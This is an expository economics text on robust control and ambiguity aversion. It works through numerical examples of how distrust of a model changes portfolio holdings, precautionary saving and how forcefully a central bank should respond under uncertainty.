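An investor with $100 who trusts her model holds $47 of equities and $53 of bonds. With η = 5, she holds $23 of equities and $77 of bonds. Her bond holdings are almost half again as large, but her total is still $100, so she has hedged without accumulating, like the owner who sells her ticket for cash. If the premium is really 3 percent, her expected gain for the year falls by about $0.70, instead of the $1.41 it would fall if she trusted her model.

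How much she saves is a separate decision, and doubt can raise or lower the amount. Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023), in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, derive spending rules under which an investor who doubts her model enough to abandon equities spends less of her wealth than one who trusts it if γ is above 1, and more if γ is below 1.

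Someone has to own the equities, so doubts that everyone shares change prices rather than holdings. If everyone had η = 5 and equities made up 47 percent of all wealth, the equity premium would have to double to 12 percent, at the same volatility, for investors to hold those equities willingly. The premium can rise partly because equities become cheaper and partly because bonds become more expensive and so yield less. Maenhout finds that robustness raises the equity premium and lowers the risk-free rate, and that reasonable parameters give a premium of 4 to 6 percent. Traders call a sudden shift of this kind a flight to quality.

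### Is the penalty legitimate?

Pathak objects to the step that made the algebra work. The link between robust control and the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler depends on a constant θ, which acts as the price of a fixed entropy allowance. Once θ moves with V, the link breaks, and Pathak sees no theory of choice that supports the preferences left over. He would rather give nature the same small allowance at every instant, as Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein did in 2002. Nature then lowers the expected return by κσ no matter how much the investor holds, and she puts

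a = (μ − r − κσ)/(γσ²)

of her wealth in equities, or nothing if the premium is smaller than κσ.

With κ = 0.1875 she holds 23 percent, as before, so observing her portfolio once does not show which of the two rules she follows. The rules imply different holdings when the market changes. If the premium rises to 8 percent, Maenhout's investor increases her holding to 31 percent and Pathak's to 39. If it falls to 3 percent, Maenhout's investor still holds 12 percent, while Pathak's sells everything and is back in the no-trade interval. Doubling the volatility instead has much the same effect, with Maenhout's investor holding 6 percent and Pathak's holding nothing.

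Balter and colleagues later justified the disputed scaling. They start from a fixed allowance of entropy and require nature to leave the same amount for the future whether returns have been good or bad. The penalty per unit of entropy then rises and falls with wealth, as Maenhout had assumed. This answers the charge that the scaling was arbitrary, but Pathak's comparison still matters because an investor with a fixed allowance must have an η that changes with the premium and the volatility. In this derivation, she is unsure of the average return but never questions the assumption that each year's return is independent of the last.

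### What a long-term investor fears

Balter and colleagues then let nature use its entropy allowance to distort the odds wherever this hurts the investor most. Their simplest example has two periods. In each, equities gain 25 percent with probability 0.7 or lose 20 percent otherwise, and the bond pays 2.5 percent. An investor with γ = 2 who trusts these odds puts about 95 percent of her wealth in equities. She puts in about 70 percent with an entropy allowance of 0.01, and about 55 percent with an allowance of 0.04.

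Nature lowers the chance of a gain in both periods, but it lowers the second-period chance more after a loss than after a gain. An investor with γ above 1 likes equities better if bad returns tend to come before good prospects, because the recovery makes up for part of the loss. The extra equities she would buy for this reason are her intertemporal hedging demand. The worst model for her is therefore one in which poor prospects follow losses, which removes this protection. An investor with γ below 1 prefers to speculate and buys more when gains and good prospects come together, so she fears that returns will reverse. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), the investor ignores the future course of returns and fears neither pattern. Balter and colleagues point out that most applications of robust control with a penalty assume logarithmic utility because it is easy to solve, and so leave out this kind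 of misspecification.

The cautious investor therefore holds fewer equities after a loss than after a gain, even though nothing has changed under her baseline model. The difference is tiny over two periods. With an infinite horizon, a risk-averse and sufficiently impatient investor can become so pessimistic after a run of losses that she leaves the market. Her beliefs look like those of someone who extrapolates from recent returns, but she has learned nothing from them and is only guarding against a different model.

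Some hedging demand remains if the equity premium reverts to its average in the baseline model. In *Robust portfolio rules and detection-error probabilities for a mean-reverting risk premium*, Maenhout (2006) finds that robustness lowers the investor's total equity holding but raises the share of it held as an intertemporal hedge.

A small doubt about a model can also reduce an investor's equity holding more than a large one. *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Ambiguous Return Predictability* (Chen, Ju and Miao, 2013) studies an investor who is unsure whether dividend yields predict returns, and sets her ambiguity aversion using Ellsberg-type experiments. When yields are high and she is certain that they predict returns, she puts all her wealth in equities. A very small probability that returns are unpredictable makes her cut that holding sharply, and as the probability grows further she gradually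 buys some back. At the lowest point, she may hold half as much equity as an investor who averages the two models, and less than she would if she were sure that yields predicted nothing.

When yields are high, a good return makes the predictability model more credible, which raises expected future returns, and a bad return does the opposite. The ambiguity-averse investor's pessimistic beliefs respond much more strongly to this news than the averaging investor's do. Equities would therefore gain when her prospects improved and lose when they worsened, so she protects herself by holding fewer of them. Chen and colleagues calculate that following the averaging strategy instead could cost her the equivalent of more than 15 percent of her initial wealth.

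### When the hedge is a bigger bet

The investors discussed so far all respond to doubt by holding fewer equities. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, shows that doubt does not always have this effect, even with one safe asset and one uncertain one. His counterexample uses smooth ambiguity preferences. An investor has $2. She values each dollar equally up to $3, and each dollar beyond that 30 percent as much. She considers two models of what she might gain or lose on each dollar invested in the uncertain asset.

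| Model | Her weight | Possible results per dollar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | −1 (20%), 0 (20%), +1 (60%) | +0.40 |
| Rough | 5% | −1 (20%), −0.25 (15%), +0.75 (35%), +1.25 (30%) | +0.40 |

If she is neutral to ambiguity, she invests $1. A gain of $1 in the calm model then takes her to $3, where money starts to matter less. Her expected utility is 2.40 if the calm model is true and about 2.35 if the rough one is. An ambiguity-averse investor gives more weight to the rough model because it is the worse of the two. In that model, the most likely result is a gain of 75 cents per dollar invested, so she has to invest $1.33 for that gain to take her to $3. She therefore invests more than $1 once her ambiguity aversion passes about 20. At 50 she invests about $1.20, and as her aversion grows without limit the amount approaches $1.33.

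At $1.33, her expected utility is 2.393 under both models, so she no longer cares which is true. She has hedged completely by moving a third of her safe money into the uncertain asset.

Gollier compares the result to Giffen goods, the textbook curiosities that people buy more of when the price rises. He thinks such cases are rare and gives conditions that exclude them. The most useful is that the models can be ranked by likelihood ratio, meaning that for any two of them, higher returns always count as stronger evidence for the better one. Normal distributions with the same variance and different means pass this test. In a version with normal beliefs about the mean, Gollier shows that the investor acts as if the variance of returns were

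σ² + (1 + k)s²

where s is the standard deviation of her beliefs about the mean and k is her ambiguity aversion. More aversion always means a smaller holding, and more data, by shrinking s, reduces the effect. Since investors in equities mostly have reason to doubt the average return, this case is closer to their situation than the counterexample, which needs two models with equal averages and a sharp bend in the value of money. The counterexample is more relevant to someone with a target to reach, such as a debt to repay by a certain date.

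### Several risky assets

With more than one risky asset, the investor can also move money toward the ones she understands. Suppose domestic and foreign equities are uncorrelated and each has a premium of 6 percent and a volatility of 16 percent. She has γ = 5 and marks down each premium by a fixed amount, as Pathak's investor does. If she takes half a point off the domestic premium and 1.5 points off the foreign one, she holds 43 percent of her wealth in domestic equities and 35 percent in foreign ones. If she takes off 4 and 5 points instead, she holds 16 and 8 percent. The markdowns differ by one point in both cases, but in the second she holds twice as much in domestic equities as in foreign ones. Uppal and Wang (2003), in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, find this pattern in a robust-control model with many stocks. When ambiguity about the stocks as a whole is high,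 small differences in ambiguity between them leave the investor badly underdiversified.

An investor who distrusts her model may even hold more risky assets in total. *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* (Xepapadeas and Vardas, 2004) obtains this result with two risky assets, and *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings with Stochastic Investment Opportunity Set* (Vardas and Xepapadeas, 2005) extends it to markets where expected returns or volatility change over time. An example with fixed markdowns shows how this can happen. Suppose domestic equities have a premium of 6 percent and a volatility of 16 percent, foreign equities have a premium of 12 percent and a volatility of 32 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The investor trusts the domestic figures but takes 2 percentage points off the foreign premium.

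| | Trusts both | Doubts foreign equities |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic equities | 26% | 43% |
| Foreign equities | 13% | 2% |
| Bond | 61% | 54% |
| Volatility of the portfolio | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Yearly cost if the foreign premium is 2 points too high | 0.26% of wealth | 0.04% of wealth |

Domestic equities are a close substitute for foreign ones but only half as volatile, so the investor needs more of them to replace the foreign equities she sells. Her holding of the safe asset falls, although she now depends far less on the model she distrusts. Vardas and Xepapadeas find that the value of θ does not affect whether total risky holdings rise. They also suggest that the shift toward domestic equities, the asset she trusts, may help explain home bias, the tendency of investors to own mostly domestic equities.

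### Managers who are paid like option holders

A fund manager may have less reason than an owner to protect the fund in a bad market. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, model a manager whose fund starts at 10 and who is paid, after ten years, a fixed 0.02 plus 20 percent of any amount above 1. If the fund ends below 1, she gets the same pay however much is left, so her objective is not concave, and over some range of wealth she gains from taking more risk. She believes the stock has an expected return of 9 percent with probability 0.8 and 3 percent with probability 0.2, and she updates these beliefs as she observes prices.

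Ambiguity aversion makes the investor act as if the good case were less likely. Its probability of 0.8 is distorted to 0.733 at the lowest level of aversion that Borgonovo and colleagues report, and to 0.086 at the highest. At intermediate levels of wealth, going from low to high aversion roughly halves the fraction of the fund in the stock. When they varied three settings at once, stronger ambiguity aversion lowered the distorted probability by about 0.45 on average, a more optimistic prior raised it by 0.16, and risk aversion hardly changed it.

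The manager's best plan lets the fund fall to zero in sufficiently bad markets, because money left there would earn her nothing. Greater risk aversion shrinks the set of markets in which she does this, but greater ambiguity aversion enlarges it, even though it also makes her hold less stock. The larger set does not by itself establish that the fund is more likely to end with nothing, because Borgonovo and colleagues rank markets by how much it costs today to secure a dollar in each, and this ranking depends on the manager's beliefs. It does show that holding less in risky assets need not protect the fund's investors better.

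### When nothing is safe

In Maenhout's rule, the bond is safe by assumption. The investor allows for errors in her model of equity returns but treats the bond's return, r, as certain. Actual bonds are exposed to inflation and default, and an investor may distrust her model of those risks too.

Suppose the investor fears that the expected real return on equities could be up to m points lower than her model predicts, and the return on the bond up to n points lower, both at once. If she owns some of each, the worst-case equity premium is μ − r − (m − n), so only the difference between the two doubts matters. With the earlier figures and m = 3, she holds 23 percent in equities if she trusts the bond completely (n = 0). If n is also 3, she holds 47 percent, the same as an investor with no doubts. If n is 4, she holds 55 percent, so distrust has shifted some of her money from bonds to equities.

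The result is similar with many assets. *Keynes Meets Markowitz*, by Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues, contrasts Keynes's advice to concentrate on a few familiar assets with Markowitz's advice to diversify. In their model, an investor who finds all assets equally ambiguous holds Markowitz's fully diversified portfolio. If some assets are more familiar than others, her portfolio depends on how much more familiar they are.

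Under Maenhout's penalty, nature's distortion is larger for a more volatile portfolio, so equal distrust does not cancel in the same way. Suppose inflation gives the bond a real volatility of 4 percent, unrelated to equities. An investor with γ = 5 who trusts her model now holds 50 percent of her wealth in equities, while one with the same γ and η = 5 holds 28 percent. However large η becomes, the equity share never falls below about 6 percent, because neither asset is safe and that share gives the least volatile mix of the two.

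The reservoir manager is in this position if she does not know whether to expect a drought or a flood. Neither stored water nor empty space behind the dam is a safe asset for her, and her best hedge may be a partly full reservoir.

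## Theory of saving: fear of a wrong model works like patience

The investors in the last section chose how to invest a fixed amount of wealth. When an agent also chooses how much to spend, doubt about its future income usually makes it save more. The results that show this are the strongest formal support for the idea that distrust of a model leads to accumulation.

Suppose a saver earns 100 this year and expects to earn 100 on average next year. She can save or borrow at an interest rate of zero, she cares equally about the two years, and spending c in a year gives her utility −(200 − c)². If she trusts her forecast, she spends 100 this year, however much next year's income varies around its average. An extra dollar is worth 2(200 − c) to her, which is linear in c, so the average value of an extra dollar next year depends only on her average income.

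Precautionary saving is the extra saving that uncertainty causes. In the standard theory, it requires convex marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar gains more value when spending falls by some amount than it loses when spending rises by the same amount. This saver's marginal utility is not convex, so ordinary risk never makes her save more.

Now suppose she knows only that next year's average income lies between 90 and 110, and she follows the maxmin rule. The worst model has an average of 90, so she splits 190 evenly between the two years, spending 95 now and saving 5. If the average is 100, she will have 105 to spend next year, on average.

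She has accumulated, because her savings have risen from 0 to 5, but she has not hedged. The average amount she can spend next year ranged from 90 to 110 across her models before she saved, and now ranges from 95 to 115, so the gap is still 20.

Ambiguity also has a larger effect than risk when the uncertainty is small. A saver with logarithmic utility, whose marginal utility is convex, saves about 0.50 if next year's income is equally likely to be 90 or 110. If it is instead a fixed amount that she knows only to be between 90 and 110, she saves 5. When the range shrinks to 95 to 105, her saving against risk falls by about three quarters, to about 0.12, while her saving against ambiguity falls by half, to 2.5.

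### Where the patience comes from

The penalised rule from robust control gives the quadratic saver the same motive in a different form. Suppose her baseline model is that next year's income is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation σ, and adversarial nature can distort this model at a price θ. If she saves k, the value she places on next year is

−[θ/(θ − 2σ²)] × (100 − k)²

plus a term that does not depend on k. A saver who trusts the baseline has the same expression without the fraction in front. The fraction is greater than one, so fear of misspecification gives next year more weight compared with this year, which is also what greater patience would do.

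With σ = 10 and θ = 2,200, the weight is 1.1. The saver saves 4.76 and guards against an average income of 90.5. A saver who trusted the model but valued next year 10 percent more than this year would save the same amount, and the two would still make the same choices if their incomes changed.

The extra weight also makes her respond more strongly to news. If this year's income unexpectedly falls by $10, the trusting saver cuts this year's spending by $5 and the robust saver by $5.24. Luo and Young (2016) find that robust consumers cut their spending more after a loss of wealth than consumers with an ordinary precautionary motive do.

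The formula stops working when θ falls to 2σ², which is 200 here and is called the breakdown point. Below it, the damage from lowering average income grows faster than the penalty for doing so. The opponent can then make things infinitely bad however much the saver saves, so the theory cannot recommend any amount of saving. A saver close to the breakdown point behaves very oddly. At θ = 300 she saves half of this year's income because she guards against an average income of zero, ten standard deviations below her baseline. A single year of data would practically rule that model out, so detection error probabilities would exclude a θ this low even though it is above the breakdown point.

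### The model of Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini

*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) extended this reasoning to a whole economy with no final period. A planner decides each quarter how much to consume and how much to invest at a fixed rate of return. Households form habits, judging their spending against a running average of their past spending. Income other than the return on capital has persistent and transitory components.

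In the planner's game against adversarial nature, nature shifts the average of each quarter's income shocks, mostly those to the persistent part of income. Savers can easily keep consumption steady through a bad quarter, but not through a decline that lasts for decades. In the illustrative numbers of QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, permanent shocks are half as large as transitory ones but account for 99 percent of the variance in consumption that matters for robustness.

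Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini fitted the model to quarterly United States data from 1970 to the third quarter of 1996. They counted nondurable goods and services as consumption, and durable goods and gross private investment as investment. They estimated a discount factor of 0.997 per quarter, equivalent to a real interest rate of about 2.5 percent a year once growth is added back. The model fitted much better with habits than without. The persistent part of income had an autoregressive root of 0.998, so its shocks hardly fade. If we ignore habits, a persistent shock that first adds $1 to income builds up afterwards and supports about $2 of extra spending every quarter from then on. A transitory shock of the same initial size supports about 2 cents a quarter.

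These estimates come from a version of the model in which the planner has no fear of misspecification. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini had to estimate it that way, because data on consumption and investment cannot reveal θ. To see why, start with a trusting saver whose discount factor β exactly offsets the interest rate, so that she expects her spending to stay level. A robust saver with the same β would save more. She makes the same choices as the trusting saver in all circumstances only if she also has a lower discount factor,

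β̂ = β × [1 − 2α²/(θ(1 − β))]

where α² is the variance of the change in consumption that each period's news about income causes (again ignoring habits). Her fear makes her want to save more and her impatience makes her want to save less, and at β̂ the two cancel exactly. The table uses QuantEcon's numbers, with β = 0.95 and α² = 0.0227.

| θ | Discount factor at which a robust saver matches the trusting one | Detection error probability, 40 quarters |
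|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0.950 | 50% |
| 30.3 | 0.922 | 33% |
| 20.2 | 0.907 | 23% |
| 18.2 | 0.903 | 20% |

If a robust saver's discount factor is 0.95, a saver who trusts the model would have to be more patient to behave the same way. The robust saver's expected spending rises over time instead of staying level, because she keeps saving for declines that do not come under the baseline. QuantEcon's overview describes a concern for robustness as equivalent to an increase in impatience, but this is true only in the sense that a robust saver has to be more impatient to end up with the same savings as one who trusts the model.

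The last row of the table is just above the breakdown point, which in this model is θ = 2α²/(1 − β)². At that point β̂ equals β², so fear can offset at most one extra period of discounting. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini regarded a fear as plausible if its detection error probability was above 20 percent. With 40 quarters of data, every fear the model can represent passes that test. With 160 quarters, even the fear in the second row has a detection error probability of only 2 percent, so the data limit fear more tightly than the breakdown point does.

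An observer therefore cannot infer distrust from a large stock of savings. In QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model*, consumers differ in how much they trust their income models but save identically, because those with more fear also have less patience. Asset prices can distinguish fear from patience, and Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini used them to do so. A model without fear fits American saving as well as theirs does, so their model's good fit is not evidence that Americans fear misspecification.

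### Households that cannot insure or borrow

The exact match with patience depends on quadratic utility. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (Ma, Stachurski and Wu, 2026) gives an example with logarithmic utility, a discount factor of 0.5, an interest rate of zero and θ = 1. Next period's income is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A robust household with 5.6 to spend saves 1, as a trusting household with a discount factor of 0.52 would. With 8.7 to spend, it saves 2, and the matching discount factor is 0.51. Fear raises the matching discount factor less when the household is richer, because uncertain wages make up a smaller part of its future resources.

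Ma and colleagues study an economy in which many such households face separate income shocks that they can neither insure nor borrow against. The households save in a riskless asset, and firms use the savings as capital. If each period's income is independent of the last, greater fear of misspecification raises saving at every level of wealth where the household was already saving. The whole distribution of wealth shifts upward at given prices. Once prices adjust, the economy has more capital and a lower interest rate.

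But the wealth of even very fearful households settles below a ceiling, as long as they are impatient relative to the interest rate and their aversion to a gamble of fixed size fades as they get richer. Ma and colleagues find that the same ceiling applies at every degree of fear.

When today's income helps predict tomorrow's, more fear does not always mean more saving. In Ma and colleagues' three-period example, a household with utility √c and a discount factor of 0.75 starts with 2.08 and faces an interest rate of zero. In the second period it earns 1 or 1.56 with equal probability. In the third it has a one-in-four chance of earning 1. Otherwise it earns 9 if its second-period income was 1, and 81 if it was 1.56. The table extends their example to two more values of θ.

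| θ | Worst-case chance of the low second-period income | Does the household save at first? |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 50% | no |
| 1.44 | 64% | yes |
| 0.91 | 62% | no |
| 0.50 | 63% | yes |

The household saves only if the worst-case chance of a low second-period income is above 62.5 percent, because it would need the savings when that income is low. As θ falls from 1.44 to 0.91, the household stops counting on the income of 81. A high second-period income then looks less valuable, so the opponent has less to gain by making a low one likely. As θ falls further, the opponent shifts the odds more for any given difference in value, and this eventually outweighs the smaller difference.

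The amounts in this example are tiny, but in a longer calculation by Ma and colleagues, saving is 25 percent lower at the higher of two levels of fear. Their result corrects a 2019 proposition by Bommier and Le Grand that saving always rises with fear.

These reversals occur when two positive degrees of fear are compared. If a higher income today makes a higher income tomorrow more likely, every household with some fear saves at least as much as it would if it trusted its model, and equilibrium interest rates are always lower than under full trust. This result can fail if incomes do not have that property.

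### When everyone wants to save

When households can only lend to one another, they cannot all accumulate, because one household's savings are another's debts. *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Young, 2015) studies this case using household incomes from a long-running American survey. If households trust their models of income, the equilibrium interest rate is 2.92 percent. It falls to 2.63 percent when they fear models with a detection error probability of 40 percent, and to 1.98 percent when that probability is 16 percent. Total saving is zero in all three cases, because the interest rate falls until households' desire to save out of caution is exactly offset by their impatience to spend.

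The real interest rate in the United States averaged about 1.9 percent between 1981 and 2010. Luo and colleagues need a risk-aversion coefficient of 14.5 to match this rate if households do not fear that their model is wrong. A coefficient of 4.5 is enough if households do have this fear, with a detection error probability of 17 percent. They estimate that a typical household would give up about 15 percent of its initial wealth to eliminate its doubts.

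The theory is less convincing at explaining why interest rates fell. Luo and colleagues have to lower the detection error probability from 46 to 6 percent to take the rate from 3.1 percent in 1980–1995 to 1.5 percent in 1996–2010. Households in the later period would then be guarding against models that the data nearly reject. Other economists attribute the decline to ageing populations and savings from emerging economies, which can lower rates even if nobody distrusts a model.

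### Ambiguity prudence

Savers with smooth ambiguity preferences do not always save more when they become unsure of the probabilities. Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, called the tendency to save more in this case ambiguity prudence and set out conditions for it. An ambiguity-averse saver has a concave φ, so she values next year at less than her average expected utility across the models. The difference is her ambiguity premium.

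Saving makes her better off next year under every model. If her ambiguity aversion, measured by −φ″/φ′, declines as she becomes better off, saving also shrinks the premium, which gives her a second reason to save. If her aversion increases, saving raises the premium, which gives her a reason to save less. Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, isolate this effect by assuming quadratic utility and models that all agree on average income. She then saves extra if her ambiguity aversion is decreasing, saves nothing extra if it is constant, and borrows if it is increasing.

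Multiplier preferences, the penalised version of robust control, correspond to constant ambiguity aversion. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's saver still saves extra, because the models she fears have lower average incomes than her baseline. A saver with smooth ambiguity preferences also saves extra when her models have different average incomes. Suppose the quadratic saver from the start of this section gives equal weight to average incomes of 90 and 110, and φ(x) = −exp(−x/4000). She acts as if the lower average had a 73 percent probability and saves 2.27. As her ambiguity aversion grows without limit, her saving approaches the maxmin saver's 5.

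Osaki and Schlesinger prove a more general version for savers whose marginal utility is convex and whose models can be ranked by stochastic dominance. Ambiguity raises their saving if their ambiguity aversion is constant or decreasing, and may raise or lower it if their ambiguity aversion is increasing. When ambiguity aversion is constant, a more ambiguity-averse saver always saves more.

*Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity* (Suen, 2022) compares how much a person saves when her future income is certain, when it is risky with known probabilities, and when the probabilities are unknown (ambiguity). Fairly weak conditions guarantee that she saves more under ambiguity than under certainty, but she may still save less than she would under a known risk. So a person who saves a lot in uncertain times may be responding entirely to risk, and might save even more if she knew the odds.

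### When the return on savings is in doubt

All these savers could put money into something safe. Suppose instead that a worker has 100 to divide between her working years and her retirement, has no other income, and does not know what her savings will earn. She has the power utility of the last section, with risk aversion γ, and cares equally about the two periods. If she trusts a model in which each dollar saved returns exactly a dollar, she saves 50. If she believes that a dollar could return anything from 0.70 to 1.30 and follows the maxmin rule, she plans for R = 0.70 and saves

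100/(1 + R^((γ−1)/γ))

| γ | Savings | Retirement spending across her models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.6 | 39.7 to 73.6 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 38.1 to 70.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 35 to 65 |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 28.8 to 53.5 |

A low return makes her poorer in retirement, which is a reason to save more. It also reduces the reward for saving, which is a reason to spend more now. The first effect is stronger when γ is above 1, and the second when γ is below 1.

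The last column shows that accumulating more now means hedging less. The worker with γ = 4 builds up a larger stock, but her retirement depends more on which model is true than if she had saved 50. The worker with γ = 0.5 reduces this dependence by saving less.

With power utility, 1/γ is also the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between periods when the return changes. In *Robust comparative statics for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023) prove that whether a shock raises or lowers saving depends on whether this elasticity is above or below one, for a broad class of preferences in which choices scale with wealth. Luo and colleagues cite three estimates of the elasticity: a literature survey favours 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for selective reporting, a study of consumer expectations gives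 0.8, and another study finds a value well above one. Only the first two imply that people who doubt the return on their savings save more.

Doubts about returns also affect the distribution of wealth. In *Robustness, Household Heterogeneity and Business Cycles* (Djeutem and Xu, 2023), households face a borrowing limit and distrust their models of a risky asset's return. The strength of the distortion they fear rises and falls with their wealth, so rich and poor households put different fractions of their wealth into the risky asset, and the distribution of wealth has thicker tails than it would without distrust.

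An agent can even be unsure how much weight to give its own future. *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (Pham and Pham, 2025) studies households that care about utility in the worse of their two periods as well as total utility. Economists can interpret this extra concern as aversion to ambiguity about the discount factor. It leads a household to spread its spending more evenly. Suppose a household earns 100 when young and nothing when old, with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.8. Without the concern, it saves 44. With a strong concern, it saves 50 when each dollar returns a dollar, but only 33 when each dollar returns two, because saving 44 would then leave it much poorer in youth than in old age.

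### Will the saver keep to her plan?

A maxmin saver who decides year by year may make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing has surprised her. Suppose the quadratic saver earns 100 this year and considers two models of the next two years. Her average income is 90 and then 110 in one model, and 110 and then 90 in the other. Her actual income varies around these averages, so she cannot be sure from next year's income which model is true.

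Her total income over the three years averages 300 under both models, so she spends 100 this year. She also plans to spend 100 next year if she earns 100, an income that is equally likely under both models. But once she has earned that 100, only the final year's income is still uncertain. It averages 90 under the worse of her two models, so she spends 95 instead. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If she foresaw it, she might pay to commit herself to her original plan.

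She can avoid the problem by enlarging her set of models. The rule that Pathak preferred for investors, from *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns* (Chen and Epstein, 2002), uses a larger set of this kind, which economists call rectangular. In such a set, how far the true model may depart from hers at each instant does not depend on how far it departed earlier. The set in the example becomes rectangular when the saver also allows for two years that average 90 and two that average 110. Her worst case is then 280 over three years, so she spends 93.3 this year and plans to spend 98.3 next year if she earns 100, and she keeps to that plan when next year comes.

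Supporters of rectangular sets object that robust control lacks this property when it sets a single entropy allowance for the whole future. An opponent who uses much of the allowance early has less left for later, just as a bad year in the example rules out a second one. An agent that grants the opponent a fresh allowance each year may depart from its original plan.

Defenders of robust control can reply that the version with a penalty does not have this problem. The agent computes the value of each period from the value of the next, using the same θ throughout, so it has no reason to revise its plan later. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini use this version, as do Ma and colleagues. Defenders can also reply that rectangular sets leave out information the agent may have. The saver in the example puts away 6.7 this year to guard against two bad years in a row, although in both of her original models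 a good year follows a bad one.

The second reply depends on how well the saver knows that good years follow bad ones. If she has strong evidence for this, the rectangular set makes her save too much, but if she merely assumed it, the extra saving protects her against a mistake she could easily have made. A reservoir manager faces the same choice when deciding whether to store enough water for one dry year or two in a row.

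## Calculations from economic policy: robust rules can be gentler or more forceful

Unlike investors and savers, who mostly choose how much to bet and how much to store, a central bank mainly chooses how hard to intervene. When news suggests that inflation will miss its target, the bank has to decide how far to move interest rates without fully trusting the model that predicts the effect. Many central bankers see this as a reason to move less. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) quotes Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, as saying in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Yet when economists began to calculate robust policies for central banks, most called for larger moves than a bank that trusted its model would make.

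### Brainard's case for doing less

The argument for small steps goes back to William Brainard's 1967 paper *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy*. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the model. Inflation will miss its target by x if the bank does nothing. The bank observes x and raises its interest rate by r, which leaves a miss of

y = x − br + u

where b is the effect of the interest rate and u is a further shock that the bank cannot foresee. The bank wants the average of y² to be as small as possible. If it knew b, it would set r = x/b and remove the whole of x.

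Suppose instead that b has mean k and variance v. After a shock of x = 1, the average squared miss is (1 − kr)² + vr², plus the variance of u. The response that minimises it is

r = k/(k² + v)

With k = 1 and v = 0.25, the bank moves by 0.8. A full response of 1 would hit the target on average, but its average squared miss would be 0.25, because a larger move magnifies any error about b. Moving by 0.8 misses by 0.2 on average but lowers the average squared miss to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

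The variance of u does not appear in the formula. The bank can do nothing about u, so doubt about u is no reason to move less. Barlevy complains that people sometimes cite Brainard's result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard was careful to limit it to certain kinds of uncertainty.

### The worst-case rule under the same doubt

The bank faces a variance of 0.25 if the effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Suppose instead that the bank knows only that the effect lies between those two numbers, and that it chooses the response with the smallest worst-case miss.

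After a shock of 1, a response of r leaves inflation 1 − 0.5r above target if the effect is weak (0.5) and 1.5r − 1 below target if it is strong (1.5). Raising r reduces the overshoot and increases the undershoot, so the largest possible miss is smallest when the two are equal, at r = 1, where both are 0.5. Brainard's response of 0.8 would leave inflation 0.6 above target if the effect were weak. The worst-case bank therefore responds as strongly as a bank that is certain the effect is 1, and more strongly than a bank that averages over the possibilities.

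Barlevy derives the general rule that the bank divides the shock by the midpoint of the range, as long as it is sure that the effect is positive. The table shows this rule for a bank whose best guess of the effect is always 1.

| Range of possible effects | Response to a shock of 1 | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
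| 0.01 to 1.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| −0.01 to 2.01 | 0 | 1 |

The bank moves less than it would under certainty if it mainly worries that its instrument is too strong, and more if it mainly worries that the instrument is too weak. Barlevy adds that when a bank builds its range from past data, errors in either direction are usually equally hard to detect, so the range is symmetric and doubt does not change the response.

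In the last row, the bank is unsure of the sign of the rate's effect. Inflation moves further from its target if the bank raises the rate and the effect is negative, or lowers the rate and the effect is positive. Doing nothing misses the target by 1 under every model, and every other choice has a larger worst-case miss. The investor in a no-trade interval stays out for the same reason, since she cannot tell whether the asset's expected gain is positive or negative. In both cases, inaction is a hedge because it is the only position whose result does not depend on the model.

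The jump from 1 to 0 is sudden because the choice hardly matters in the worst case. When the range runs from exactly 0 to 2, every response between 0 and 1 has the same largest miss. With a range of −0.01 to 2.01, a response of 1 risks a miss of 1.01, so the bank gives up the chance of removing the shock completely to avoid an extra miss of 0.01. Barlevy concedes that a minor consideration is driving the decision here. A bank that weighted every effect in the range equally would respond by about 0.75 in both of the last two rows.

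### Doubt about the economy itself

In these examples the bank knows what will happen if it does nothing. Thomas Sargent, one of the first economists to argue that robust policy could be more forceful, worked in 1999 on a model in which the bank's errors could persist from one period to the next. Barlevy uses a simpler example to show why persistence matters. The shock to inflation follows

x(t) = ρx(t − 1) + e(t)

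where ρ measures how much of last period's shock remains and e is new. The bank must set its interest rate before it sees x(t), so it moves by some multiple a of last period's shock. The effect of the interest rate is 1, and the bank is sure of that. If it also knew ρ, it would set a = ρ.

Suppose it knows only that ρ is between 0.3 and 0.9. Its average squared miss, beyond what e makes unavoidable, is proportional to

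(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²)

At the midpoint, a = 0.6, this loss is 0.47 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.10 if ρ is 0.3. The bank's response is off by 0.3 in either case, but persistent shocks build up over time, so the same error produces a larger loss. A bank that minimizes its worst-case loss makes the two losses equal by responding more strongly, with a = 0.71.

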